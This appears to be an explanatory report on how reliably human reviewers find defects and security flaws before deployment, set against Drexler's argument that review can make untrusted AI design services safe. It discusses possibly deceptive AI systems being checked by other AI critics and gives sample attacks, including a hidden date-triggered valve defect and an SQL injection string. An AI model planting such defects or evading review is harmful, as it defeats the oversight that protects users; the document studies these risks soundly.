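# How Well Human Reviewers Verify Complex Software and Engineering Designs Before Use

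## Review before use: the terms and the claim it has to support

In review before use, people other than the author examine a finished design or program before it goes into operation. Programmers read each other's code before it goes into a product, structural engineers check one another's calculations, chip makers check a circuit before paying to manufacture it, and aviation authorities examine an aircraft before it may carry passengers. Review is worthwhile because a mistake on a drawing may take an afternoon to correct, while the same mistake in a finished bridge can kill people. How often reviewers find the mistakes is an empirical question.

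Review before use has also taken on a role in arguments about artificial intelligence. A process with a narrow task, a fixed time and a fixed budget may still release a product that runs in any number of copies for as long as people want. If inspecting the product can limit the consequences, people could rely on the inspection and accept designs from a machine they neither trust nor understand.

### Drexler's claim about bounded services

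In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world. These services are many separate systems, each with a task such as translating a text or proposing a circuit. Together they could do whatever a general intelligence could do, including developing new services.

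The safety argument depends on the tasks being bounded. An agent whose goal concerns the indefinite future has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any such goal. Neither helps a system translate one sentence, and developers selecting for efficiency would count effort spent on them against it. Drexler writes that such services "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Building a service is also a bounded task, because someone wants a system for a given job, on given machines, within an acceptably short time. The same is true of building the system that builds the service.

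Drexler's worked example is engineering design. A conversational system finds out what the client wants, and another component turns this informal description into a formal technical specification. The core of the process then generates candidate designs, simulates them, and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Designs that pass AI-supported screening and comparison with competing designs may go into use, and experience with them informs later designs.

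Review enters at that last step. Drexler argues that the product lends itself to "extensive pre-deployment testing and validation" because it is stable and has a specific purpose. He notes that engineers working on complex systems already apply several methods of analysis to one proposal, compare rival proposals, send them to independent reviewers and have one team attack what another defends. All of this needs reviewers independent of the designer, and Drexler expects diverse AI systems to supply many of them. Even if some of the systems were deceptive, a single honest critic might be enough to stop the deception.

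Drexler has kept to this scheme since. An essay on "open agencies" stresses that a plan must be in a form that other systems can carry out, which gives reviewers something to read, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. In Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), AI systems propose and criticise plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out the chosen plans in steps, and other systems monitor the work and report to people.

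Drexler does not present review as sufficient. In the 2019 report, he concedes that effective human oversight "is not enough to avoid enormous problems", since people can ask for something harmful and get it. He also lists the risk that people could use AI services to build dangerous agents.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the more powerful a service is, the harder it is to make safe on its own, while weak services are hard to combine into anything competitive. In support, Ngo expects systems whose parts people can understand to lose out to systems that learn their own internal structure, which would leave reviewers with less they can follow. Ngo also expects pressure to take people out of the process altogether, since a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, for example, would only delay decisions.

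Drexler's report only partly addresses the pressure for speed. Drexler argues that basic AI research can run fast without people inside the loop because its outputs need not affect the world directly. Applications do affect it, and he says that many of them will need extensive human involvement, but he leaves them outside that part of the discussion. For design work, he gives a different reason for optimism, which is that oversight is part of the job because it is how clients get what they want. That gives a client good reason to check that the product does what it should, but a weaker reason to pay for a long search for rare failures, especially when a competitor skips it.

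### A bounded process and an unbounded product

The limits in Drexler's scheme apply primarily to the process, restricting what it may consume and what it may do while it works. The consequences of the product depend on other factors, such as how many copies there are, how long they run and what equipment they control.

In a hypothetical case, an AI service has one hour and no network connection to write the program that operates the safety valve of a domestic boiler. In that hour, it uses some electricity and produces a few thousand lines of text. The manufacturer installs the program in 100,000 boilers. The program has a defect that, in any given hour of operation, has a one-in-a-million chance of keeping the valve shut when it should open. A 1,000-hour trial would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the defect. Together, the boilers run for 876 million hours a year, so the expected number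 of failures in that year is 876, regardless of the one-hour limit on the service.

A manufacturer can also put limits on the product. A mechanical valve could back up the program, the program could have access only to the valve, and the first thousand boilers could run for a year before the rest go on sale. Drexler's report recommends monitoring systems while they are in use for a similar reason. But some of the possible damage will come from things the product must be free to do to be useful, and for that damage the manufacturer has to rely on review. The review would have to support a bound on harm, meaning a justified upper limit on the damage an artifact can do once in use, or on the probability of such damage. Even if the review finds no faults, establishing that limit requires a calculation of what faults probably remain.

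### How source code becomes a running program

A programmer or, as is now common, an AI system writes source code, which is text in an artificial language with a small vocabulary and a strict grammar. A line might mean "if the pressure reaches 3 bar, open the valve". A processor cannot execute this text, so another program, usually a compiler, translates it into machine code, a long series of numbers that stand for elementary steps such as fetching a value from memory, comparing two values or jumping to a different step. The finished program normally also includes libraries, which are ready-made code by other people. The manufacturer copies the resulting file to every device, where the processor carries out the steps. Reviewers mostly read the source code because machine code is very hard for people to follow. Their findings therefore hold for the device only if the compiler translated the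 source code faithfully and the libraries contain what the reviewers assume.

### Defects, detection rates and false alarms

An artifact is something a person produces and reviewers examine, such as a program, a chip layout, or a set of structural drawings. Reviewers judge it against its specification, which describes what it should do. A defect is any property that makes the artifact behave differently from how it should, whether introduced by mistake or on purpose.

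Sources define "fault" differently. Course notes from the University of Washington distinguish the human error, the defect it causes in the code, the fault (a wrong internal state while the program runs) and the failure that a user might notice. The glossary of the engineers' association IEEE, as Earth System Modeling reproduces it, uses "fault" for the incorrect step in the program itself, which the Washington notes call the defect. The software-testing text *1.2.3 Errors, Defects, and Failures* notes that some defects rarely or never cause a failure because they require very specific inputs or preconditions.

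Suppose the boiler program contains 20 defects. A reviewer submits 16 reports, of which 12 describe real defects and 4 object to correct code. The detection rate is the share of the defects present that the reviewer found, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The 4 mistaken reports are false alarms. If the manufacturer repairs the 12 defects and ships the program in its boilers, the 8 that remain are escaped defects.

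Both kinds of mistake matter, because a reviewer who marked every line as suspicious would have a detection rate of 100% but would be no help. The rate also counts all defects equally, whether the 8 that were missed are all misspelt messages on the display or include the one that keeps the valve shut.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

In practice, nobody knows that there are 20 defects, so nobody can calculate the detection rate. Counting the failures that users report gives some information, but it comes late and leaves out every defect whose triggering conditions have not yet occurred.

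Another approach compares the defects found by two reviewers who work separately. If one finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, then the second reviewer found half of what the first one found. Assuming the second reviewer also found half of all the defects, the total is 20. This estimate depends on the reviewers being independent, but they often overlook the same defects, which is known as correlated misses. Their lists then overlap more than chance would produce, and the estimated total is too low. The estimate also leaves out defects that neither reviewer could have found.

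Seeding gets round the missing list by creating part of it. Before the review, someone inserts known defects into the artifact and keeps a record of them. The reviewers do not know which defects these are, and the share of them that they find serves as an estimate of their detection rate. If *S* is the number of seeded defects, *s* the number of those that the reviewers found, and *n* the number of real defects that they found, the estimated number of real defects is

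*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*

and *N* − *n* of them remain. An exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, written for testing though the arithmetic is the same for review, has 100 seeded defects. The testers find 73 of them, along with 219 real ones. The estimate is 219 × 100 / 73 = 300 real defects in all, with 81 still in the program.

The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a sample. When reviewers find 73 of 100 seeded defects, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 63% to 81%. If we take the 219 unseeded defects found as given, that range implies that between about 50 and 130 remain. If reviewers find 7 of only 10 seeded defects, the interval runs from 35% to 93%.

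The method also assumes that the seeded defects are representative of the real ones, as Simon Fraser University states explicitly, and a larger sample does not fix this weakness. People who invent defects may well invent conspicuous ones. If the testers in the exercise found 73% of the seeded defects but only half of the real ones, the 219 real defects they found would imply a total of 438, so 219 would remain rather than 81. Someone also has to remove every seeded defect afterwards and investigate each report that matches nothing on the list, since it may be a false alarm or a real defect that nobody knew about.

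### Three distinctions

A detection rate means little without the conditions under which someone measured it, and three differences in those conditions matter most.

Defects can be accidental or planted. Accidental defects are not deliberately hidden, and reviewers can learn which mistakes are common. A planted defect is one that someone put in on purpose, and an attacker can choose its position with the reviewers in mind. In the boiler program, an attacker might add a condition that holds the valve shut on a single date two years ahead, in code that looks like a routine calendar adjustment. Ordinary trials would not trigger it. The attacker also chooses the effect, so one missed flaw may be enough for the attack to succeed. A high detection rate for accidental defects is therefore weak evidence that reviewers will catch planted ones. Experimenters plant defects too, and the rate they measure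 depends on whether those defects imitate mistakes or attacks. Both rates matter for Drexler's proposal, because the 2019 report aims to make use of even those AI systems that might give deceptive answers.

It also matters whether reviewers have a trusted reference, meaning a version known to be good that they can compare with the artifact piece by piece. If last year's boiler program has run without trouble and the new one differs from it in 40 lines, reviewers can concentrate on those lines and what they affect. When the reference is complete, as when a manufactured copy should match an approved design exactly, reviewers only have to check that the two match, and machines can do much of the comparing. The comparison will not reveal defects in the reference itself. A new design has no such reference, and much of what people would want from an AI design service is new in this sense. The nearest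 substitute is an independent check, in which people who did not make the design redo the analysis, rather than just read it, and compare results.

Finally, the error may be in the artifact or in the specification. Suppose the boiler's specification requires the valve to open at 3 bar but does not cover the case where the pressure sensor breaks and reads zero. A program can follow that specification exactly and still let the boiler burst. Under the Washington definition, in which a failure is behaviour inconsistent with the specification, the program has not failed. *1.2.3 Errors, Defects, and Failures* describes how a mistake in gathering requirements becomes a defect in the requirements and then in the code. Comparing the code with the requirements will not reveal such a mistake, because the two agree.

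Better checking of the artifact does not remove this problem. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that advanced models will increasingly write code together with a mathematical proof of its correctness, which a simple program can check. Such a proof could establish that the boiler program meets its specification, but it would succeed even if the specification left out the broken sensor. In Drexler's design scheme, the AI system also helps turn the client's wishes into the formal specification, so reviewers who take the specification as given accept part of the system's work without examining it.

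## Ordinary defects in software: what inspection and code review find

Most measurements of review come from programmers looking for accidental defects in source code, which they read alongside a specification that everyone assumes is correct. These conditions favour reviewers. Since the 1970s, when IBM turned code reading into a fixed procedure, companies have counted the defects that reviewers find.

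### Fagan's inspections

Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described the inspection procedure. Four people make a good team. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the inspection. The other three are the program's designer, the coder who implemented the design, and a tester. If one person did several of these jobs, colleagues fill the remaining places. The team inspects the detailed design first, and later the code, once it compiles without errors and before anyone tests it.

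An inspection has five steps:

1. **Overview.** The team learns what the design is for. Code inspections can skip this step.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the documents alone, along with checklists and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections found most often. The main aim is to understand the material.
3. **Inspection.** A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others ask questions. When the team recognises an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reading goes on. Nobody discusses how to repair it.
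4. **Rework.** The designer or coder resolves everything on the moderator's list.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks the repairs. If they changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Inspection is slow. For code, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting, with sessions limited to two hours because teams find fewer errors after that. At these rates, four people spend about 59 hours in total inspecting a thousand lines before repairing any errors. Fagan justified the expense by arguing that repairing an error late in development could cost 10 to 100 times as much as repairing it early.

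The best result in the paper comes from the insurance company Aetna, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later testing found 8 more. The acceptance test and six months of use revealed no others, so the inspections had found 82% of the known errors. That total would not include defects triggered only by unusual inputs that had not yet occurred. The result also comes from a single program, and Fagan warned that IBM's own figures, from work on operating systems, were not representative of every situation.

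### Reviewing small changes with a tool

Most programmers today would not recognise this procedure. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes how a lighter kind of review spread from open-source projects, whose members rarely meet, to commercial ones. In its example, Google's Chrome browser, a programmer who wants to change the program submits the change and invites reviewers. A reviewer either proposes improvements or approves the change by replying "lgtm", for "looks good to me". The programmer answers the comments or uploads a new version, which starts another round, and the change joins the main program when the reviewers are satisfied.

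The reviewers usually see the old and new code side by side, with the differences in colour, and attach comments to particular lines. AI tools may comment too. The reviewers work when it suits them, without a meeting or assigned roles. The method makes it practical to review every change, but each review covers only a fragment of the program. Krutauz and colleagues cite several studies in which developers have come to use review less for finding defects early and more for discussing problems and sharing knowledge.

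### What share of the defects reviewers find

*A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) collected published detection rates for inspections of all kinds. The rates range from 8.5% to 92.7%, with a mean of 34% and a median of 30%.

The highest figure combines all the inspections of the space shuttle's software, whereas the lowest comes from an experiment and covers only readers who used a checklist and fell in the shortest of four reading-time brackets, up to two hours. Sixteen of the figures on Wagner's list come from the same experiment, and they pull the average down because none is above 21%. The others average roughly 45%, and nearly all are between 25% and 70%. Testing, in which programmers run the program and look for wrong results, does somewhat better than inspection in Wagner's survey, with a mean of 50% and a median of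 47%.

The type of defect also matters. Wagner reports an experiment in which Basili and Selby compared reading the code with functional testing, where testers choose inputs from the specification without looking at the code.

| Type of defect | Found by reading | Found by functional testing |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (a wrong formula) | 71% | 64% |
| Initialisation (a wrong starting value) | 65% | 75% |
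| Interface (parts that do not fit together) | 47% | 31% |
| Control (a wrong branch) | 43% | 67% |
| Data (wrong use of stored data) | 21% | 28% |
| Cosmetic (such as a misspelt message) | 17% | 8% |

The experiment involved only 34 defects, as Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) point out in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Readers and testers had different strengths but both did badly on data defects, and that pattern is still instructive.

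Wagner's model of quality costs gives each technique a probability of missing each defect. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that a defect survives several techniques. By the table's figures, a computation defect would get past both reading and testing about 10% of the time (0.29 × 0.36), and a data defect about 57% (0.79 × 0.72). An average for all defects would hide this difference. These products are too low if readers and testers tend to miss the same defects within a type.

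### Guiding the reader: the Bosch experiments

Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, tested whether professionals find more defects when they have better instructions. Sixty developers at the German company Bosch Telecom, in three rounds of 20, read program modules of 375 to 915 lines from systems already in operation. For each module, its author or another experienced developer had inserted defects like those that testing usually found. The analysis covered between 8 and 16 defects per module, including a few real ones the readers discovered.

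Each developer read one module with a checklist of 27 questions, such as whether the program uses any variable before giving it a value. They read a second module using perspective-based reading, which gives each member of a pair a different job. One member, the code analyst, wrote down what each function did and compared this description with the specification. The other, the tester, made up test cases and worked through the code by hand to see whether the results were right. Half the groups used the methods in the opposite order, and nobody had a time limit.

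On average, the pairs found between 58% and 78% of the defects, depending on the round and the method. Perspective-based reading did better in all three rounds, although in one, chance could explain the difference. Across the rounds, the advantage was slightly more than one standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions. Laitenberger and colleagues had expected an advantage because the method makes people work with the code, for example by writing down what a function does, rather than scan it.

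These rates are probably close to the best that two people achieve in ordinary work. The developers were taking a training course in inspection, had no time limit, and worked from a specification that the researchers considered free of defects. Most of the defects were seeded, which may have made them easier to notice than accidental ones.

Another result favours using more reviewers. Four or five pairs read each module from the two perspectives. One pair usually caught what another missed, so together they found every defect in three of the six modules and nearly every defect in the other three.

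### More reviewers and more sessions: the Lucent experiment

Adding reviewers did not help in a larger experiment on a live project. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed developers at Lucent Technologies who were writing a compiler for telephone exchange software. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, the researchers randomly assigned each piece of code to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, they also randomized whether the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

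Teams of four found no more defects per thousand lines than teams of two. Dividing the same number of reviewers into two teams did not help either. Single reviewers working in one session found fewer, but the researchers dropped this arrangement as ineffective after only seven inspections. With two teams of two, requiring repairs between their sessions doubled the typical delay before the last meeting, from about 10 working days to 20.

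Porter and colleagues could not calculate detection rates because nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so they compared the number found per thousand lines. With random assignment, this is a reasonable way to compare teams, but it does not show whether teams of two and four both found most of the defects or both found few.

Results varied widely between inspections arranged the same way. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues built a statistical model to find out why. About half of the variation was associated with the length of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether two particular reviewers out of the 11 took part. Once the model included these factors, team size, the number of sessions and repairs between sessions had no significant effect.

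The influence of the code itself is weak evidence about the quality of the review, since a long or difficult piece has more defects to find. Particular programmers also wrote particular parts of the compiler, so the model cannot separate the effect of a difficult part from that of a careless author. The effect of the two reviewers is more informative, because it means who read the code mattered more than how many people read it. Porter and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on improving how individuals read instead of rearranging the process, an approach the Bosch experiments later tested. They also cautioned that their results came from one project in one company.

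The Bosch and Lucent results are compatible. At Bosch, the two members of a pair had different jobs, and the good coverage came from pooling the work of several pairs. At Lucent, reviewers had no roles or checklists, and teams of four discarded more of their members' reports at the meeting than teams of two did. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the discarded reports were correct.

### What meetings add

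Fagan expected readers to find most errors in the meeting and to use preparation mainly to learn the material. Later measurements mostly contradict this. Porter and colleagues cite Votta's industrial study of 50 design inspections, in which only about 5% of the defects were first found at the meeting. In their own earlier experiment with graduate students, readers found similarly few new defects at meetings, and failed to report about as many that they had already found alone. Meetings at Bosch also added very little.

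The Lucent experiment is the main exception, where reviewers first found 30% of the defects at the meeting. The software engineer Watts Humphrey reported about 25%. Porter and colleagues suggest that Votta's teams were larger and perhaps better prepared, which would leave fewer defects to find at the meeting. On balance, reviewers find most defects while reading alone, provided that they are looking for defects at that stage. Replacing the meeting with written comments therefore probably misses fewer defects than Fagan would have predicted.

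Meetings also filter out issues that reviewers raised by mistake. At Lucent, only 13% of the issues that reviewers brought to the meeting turned out to be defects that would affect how the program ran, and the teams rejected about a quarter of the issues at the meeting. In tool-based review, the author and reviewers do this sorting in writing.

### How much code, and how fast

The figures about code review that programmers quote most often come from Cisco Systems, where 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews over ten months. Smart Bear, which sells the review tool they used, analysed the data and published a summary on CM Crossroads, a website for software developers. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, and Smart Bear calls 400 the absolute maximum. It advises going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour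 and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It suspects that reviewers who go faster than 1,000 lines an hour are not really looking at the code.

Smart Bear has a commercial interest in showing that short reviews with a tool work well, and its summary leaves the statistical methods to a book. The study also did not assign review sizes at random, and large changes may contain fewer defects per line, for example because a programmer moved a block of old code to another file. The reviews at Cisco averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few very large changes may account for much of that average, but it suggests that a good deal of the code went through reviews larger than Smart Bear recommends.

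Smart Bear's speed limit is about three times Fagan's pace, while some of the inspection guides that Wagner cites recommend only one page of 300 words an hour. Reviewers also appear to tire early. In Dunsmore's *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002), students had up to two hours to inspect about 200 lines, but on average they found only half a defect more after the first hour. This could also mean that they had already found all they could. Spending more time does not reliably uncover more defects. At Lucent, preparation time correlated only weakly with the number found, and Porter and colleagues note that finding defects itself takes time, so the cause may run in either direction.

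In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the code's author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers beforehand, and these reviews found hardly any defects. Writing the notes might have led authors to find their own mistakes first. Or the notes might have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the author said, without asking whether it should. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes. This is a judgement, since there was no count of the defects that remained.

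### Defects spread over several places

Dunsmore's experiment shows which defects readers struggle with. Forty-one third-year computer science students at the University of Strathclyde inspected an extension to a library system. They had already written a version of the system. They worked in two groups, and each group's code contained ten defects, some naturally occurring. Students in one group found an average of 6.3 defects, and those in the other found 6.7.

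The hardest defects to find were mostly those that a reader could understand only with information from outside the 200 lines. The students had this information, but at most half of them found each defect of this kind, except for three that other clues revealed. One defect was a call to a routine named "purge" several lines too early. To see the mistake, a reader had to know what the routine did, but most students read the code from top to bottom and reached the call before the routine's code. Only 6 of 18 students noticed the mistake, 5 of them after reading well past the line.

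Dunsmore relates the problem to object-oriented programming, a widespread style that divides a program into many small parts that rely on one another, so closely related instructions end up far apart. Reviewing small changes could make this worse, because the screen shows the changed lines and a defect may lie in how they affect unchanged ones. For instance, a programmer might change the boiler program to store pressure in a different unit. Every changed line could be correct while an old line elsewhere still uses the stored value as if it were in the previous unit.

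All 41 students missed a defect in which the program deleted items from a list while stepping through it. An experienced programmer might well recognise this mistake, but the result shows that many independent readers can all overlook the same defect.

### Estimating the defects that remain

A manager who has just received the reviewers' lists would like to know how many defects are still in the code. Comparing two reviewers' lists, as in the earlier example, gives an estimate. The method is called capture–recapture, because biologists count the fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

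*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If one reviewer finds 20 defects and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists, the formula gives a total of 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together the reviewers found 25 different defects, so about 5 remain.

The method assumes that every defect is equally easy to find. Suppose that a program contains 40 defects, and two reviewers each have an 80% chance of finding any of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 18 defects, 16 easy and 2 hard. They have 13 in common, almost all of them easy, and find 23 different defects between them. The formula gives a total of 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25, which suggests that 2 defects remain, when 17 actually do. This error occurs even though the reviewers did not copy from each other and followed the procedure correctly. They both find most of the easy defects, and this large overlap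 makes the estimated total too low.

Dunsmore's results can be used to check the formula against real readers. In the first group of 18 students, the number who found each of the ten defects ranged from 0 to 18. Two typical students from this group would together find about 7.6 defects, including 4.9 that both found. From these figures, the formula estimates a total of about 8.0 defects, which would leave an average of 0.4 still to be found. The true figure is 2.4. The formula misses the defect that nobody found and most of what should be added for the defects that few students found.

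The opposite error occurs when reviewers look for different things, because their lists overlap less than they would by chance and the estimated total is too high. Porter and colleagues tried the method at Lucent and abandoned it, partly because reviewers often had no defects in common, which makes the formula divide by zero. Perspective-based reading encourages reviewers to find different defects, so although it improves detection, it can make the number of remaining defects harder to estimate.

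Underestimating the number of defects is more dangerous than overestimating it when the estimate is used to bound harm. The defects left out are the ones reviewers have trouble finding, and they may be at least as harmful as the rest.

### What review comments are about

Managers commonly introduce review to keep failures out of the finished product. Several departments at Bosch Telecom adopted code inspection because defects were reaching the late stage of testing in which programmers combine the parts of a system. Finding and repairing each defect at that stage cost an estimated 5,000 German marks. Krutauz and colleagues likewise say that people regard review as a major safeguard against defects in software already in use.

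Most of what reviewers report concerns how easy a program is to understand and change, rather than whether it could fail. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software, and 371 from 23 reviews by students. They counted as a defect anything the review team agreed fell short of good quality. About 75% of these were problems that did not affect the program's visible behavior, such as unclear names, missing explanations, duplicated code and misplaced functions. In the company's reviews, about one defect in five was functional, meaning it could make the program fail. Similarly, in the Lucent experiment, 18% of the issues recorded at meetings were true defects, 60% concerned style or maintenance, and 22% needed no change.

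These percentages cover only what the reviewers reported, so they don't measure what share of the functional defects they missed. The company's developers had also run quick tests before each review, which would have removed some of the obvious failures. The other findings have practical value too. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which programmers took 28% longer to add a function to a badly structured program than to a well-structured one that did the same thing, and 36% longer to correct its errors.

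A manager who wants fewer failures should still be careful about judging a review by its number of comments. A review with 40 findings may look thorough, but at the company's rate only about 8 would concern the program's behaviour. All 40 might lead to useful improvements and still leave the manager knowing little about whether the boiler valve will open.

### Defects after release

Several field studies report that the parts of a program that receive more review cause less trouble later, as we would expect if review keeps defects out of finished software. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), defects after release were less likely where more people took part in reviews and where the reviewers had more experience and knew the project better. Thompson and Wagner, in one of the studies it covers, also linked wider review coverage to fewer security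 problems.

A replication by Krutauz and colleagues casts doubt on how much such measures explain. They repeated a well-known study by McIntosh and others, using the original data on Qt, a set of ready-made components for building programs, and then applied the same method to Chrome. For each part of the software, they counted the defects that people reported between one release and the next. They tried to explain these counts with measures of review, such as the number of reviewers, the length of the discussion, and how many changes an author had approved alone. They also included each part's size, its earlier defects, and how many programmers had worked on it.

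The apparent effect of review changed from one release to another and depended heavily on which measures the researchers kept in the model. Models without review measures fitted the data at least as well as those with them. Earlier defects, size and authorship were the most reliable predictors. Krutauz and colleagues discussed the result with McIntosh, who agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

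A second analysis traced how the measures depended on one another and found no direct link between review and later defects. For example, changes that went through without discussion tended to affect files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. A simple comparison would make the lack of discussion look like the cause, even though the files' history already predicted the later defects. The studies that found a benefit have the same problem, because none of them randomly assigned which code would get a thorough review.

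The replication shows that a record of who reviewed the code and how much they discussed it is a poor guide to how many defects remain. It does not show that review is useless. Chrome's developers must have every change reviewed, so the study could only compare more thorough reviews with less thorough ones, not with no review at all.

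## Security flaws: experiments with developers as reviewers

Most of the defects that reviewers looked for in the studies so far would at worst make a program fail during use. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) follows the US National Vulnerability Database in defining a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker might read secret data, alter data, or stop the system from working.

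### Why tested code can be vulnerable

Suppose a company website lets employees look up their pay grade. The program takes whatever the visitor types and puts it between two quotation marks in a command to the database:

`SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '...'`

A tester who types 1042 gets the record of employee 1042, and one who types a number that nobody has gets an error message, as the specification requires. But a visitor could also type `' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark closes the one that the program opened, so the database now looks for records where the number is blank or 1 equals 1, which is true of all of them. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of the command.

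A program with a security flaw can do everything its specification asks for, and so pass every functional test, but also do something else when given an input the test writers didn't consider. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), an experiment on repairing vulnerable code, a repair can likewise pass the tests without removing the vulnerability.

Vulnerabilities are also harder to allow for than accidents. A manufacturer could at least factor in the failure rate of the faulty boiler program, but an attacker who knows about a vulnerability chooses the input that triggers it and can exploit every copy within reach.

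### Developers hired for a security review

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Some allowed SQL injection. Others allowed cross-site scripting, in which a website runs an attacker's code in visitors' browsers, or cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send commands the user didn't intend.

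None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests they differed partly in how readily they reported a suspicion.

Braz and Bacchelli (2022) report in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* that Edmundson and colleagues concluded it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability, which can make manual review too expensive to be practical. The number of reviewers needed depends on how often they miss the same flaws.

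### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

Edmundson's developers were doing a security review, but in everyday code review, often nobody mentions security. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested what reviewers notice under those everyday conditions. They recruited 146 participants online, 105 of whom had programmed professionally for at least three years, and told them only that the study was about improving code review. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays.

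The researchers randomly gave 80 participants a version with an SQL injection and the other 66 a version with an unchecked quantity. The second version accepted negative numbers, and an employee could profit from entering one, much as withdrawing minus 100 dollars would increase a bank balance. Both flaws arise because the program uses an input without checking it first, and similar repairs would fix them. But SQL injection appears in textbooks and even in popular culture, whereas reviewers have to work out for themselves how someone might abuse the unchecked quantity.

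After the first review, the researchers revealed that the study was about security. They told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Missed both times | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |
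| Participants | 80 | 66 |

The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked quantity in the first review, but 14 out of 66 is 21%. Braz and colleagues also describe SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found it was about three times as high.

Both versions also contained an ordinary bug. Among reviewers given the version with the unchecked quantity, 56% found this bug, so most were evidently reading with some care, but only 21% found the vulnerability. Reviewers who found the bug were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability.

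After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it (46%), but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did (13%). The warning may not account for all of these gains, because everyone who took a second look had received it, and some might have found the flaw just by rereading the code. Eight people who missed the unchecked quantity explained that they had taken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. In practice, reviewers who know only that something is wrong may stop looking once they find a different problem.

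### Telling reviewers what to look for

A second experiment avoided the problem of the repeated reading by giving different people different instructions from the start. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 participants review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. This time everyone's code contained the same two vulnerabilities:

- **Password in the log.** When the database reported an error, the program copied the failed command into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password.
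- **Outdated algorithm.** The program scrambled passwords with MD5, a method so fast to compute that attackers can test huge numbers of guesses.

One group received no special instructions. A second group was told to look for security problems and given a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction plus a checklist based on one from OWASP, a web security organisation. One of these groups got a general checklist of 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to this code, and the other got a tailored checklist of 7 questions, all relevant. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

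| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

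A sentence or two of instruction greatly increased the share of flaws that participants found. Without it, participants together found 8 of a possible 66 flaws (12%). The other three groups found 127 of a possible 234 (54%). Few of the changes to the review process in the previous section had an effect close to this size, and this one takes almost no effort.

The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even though the tailored one nearly gave the answer away. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a real gain of 15 or 20 percentage points. The more telling result is that 22 of the 41 people with the tailored checklist missed the password in the log, even though one of the checklist's seven questions pointed to it.

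Their explanations give some idea why. A few ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others considered the right question but couldn't answer it. One participant thought about the algorithm during the review and judged MD5 a good choice. At Bosch, checklists also did less well than perspective-based reading.

### Programs that handle money

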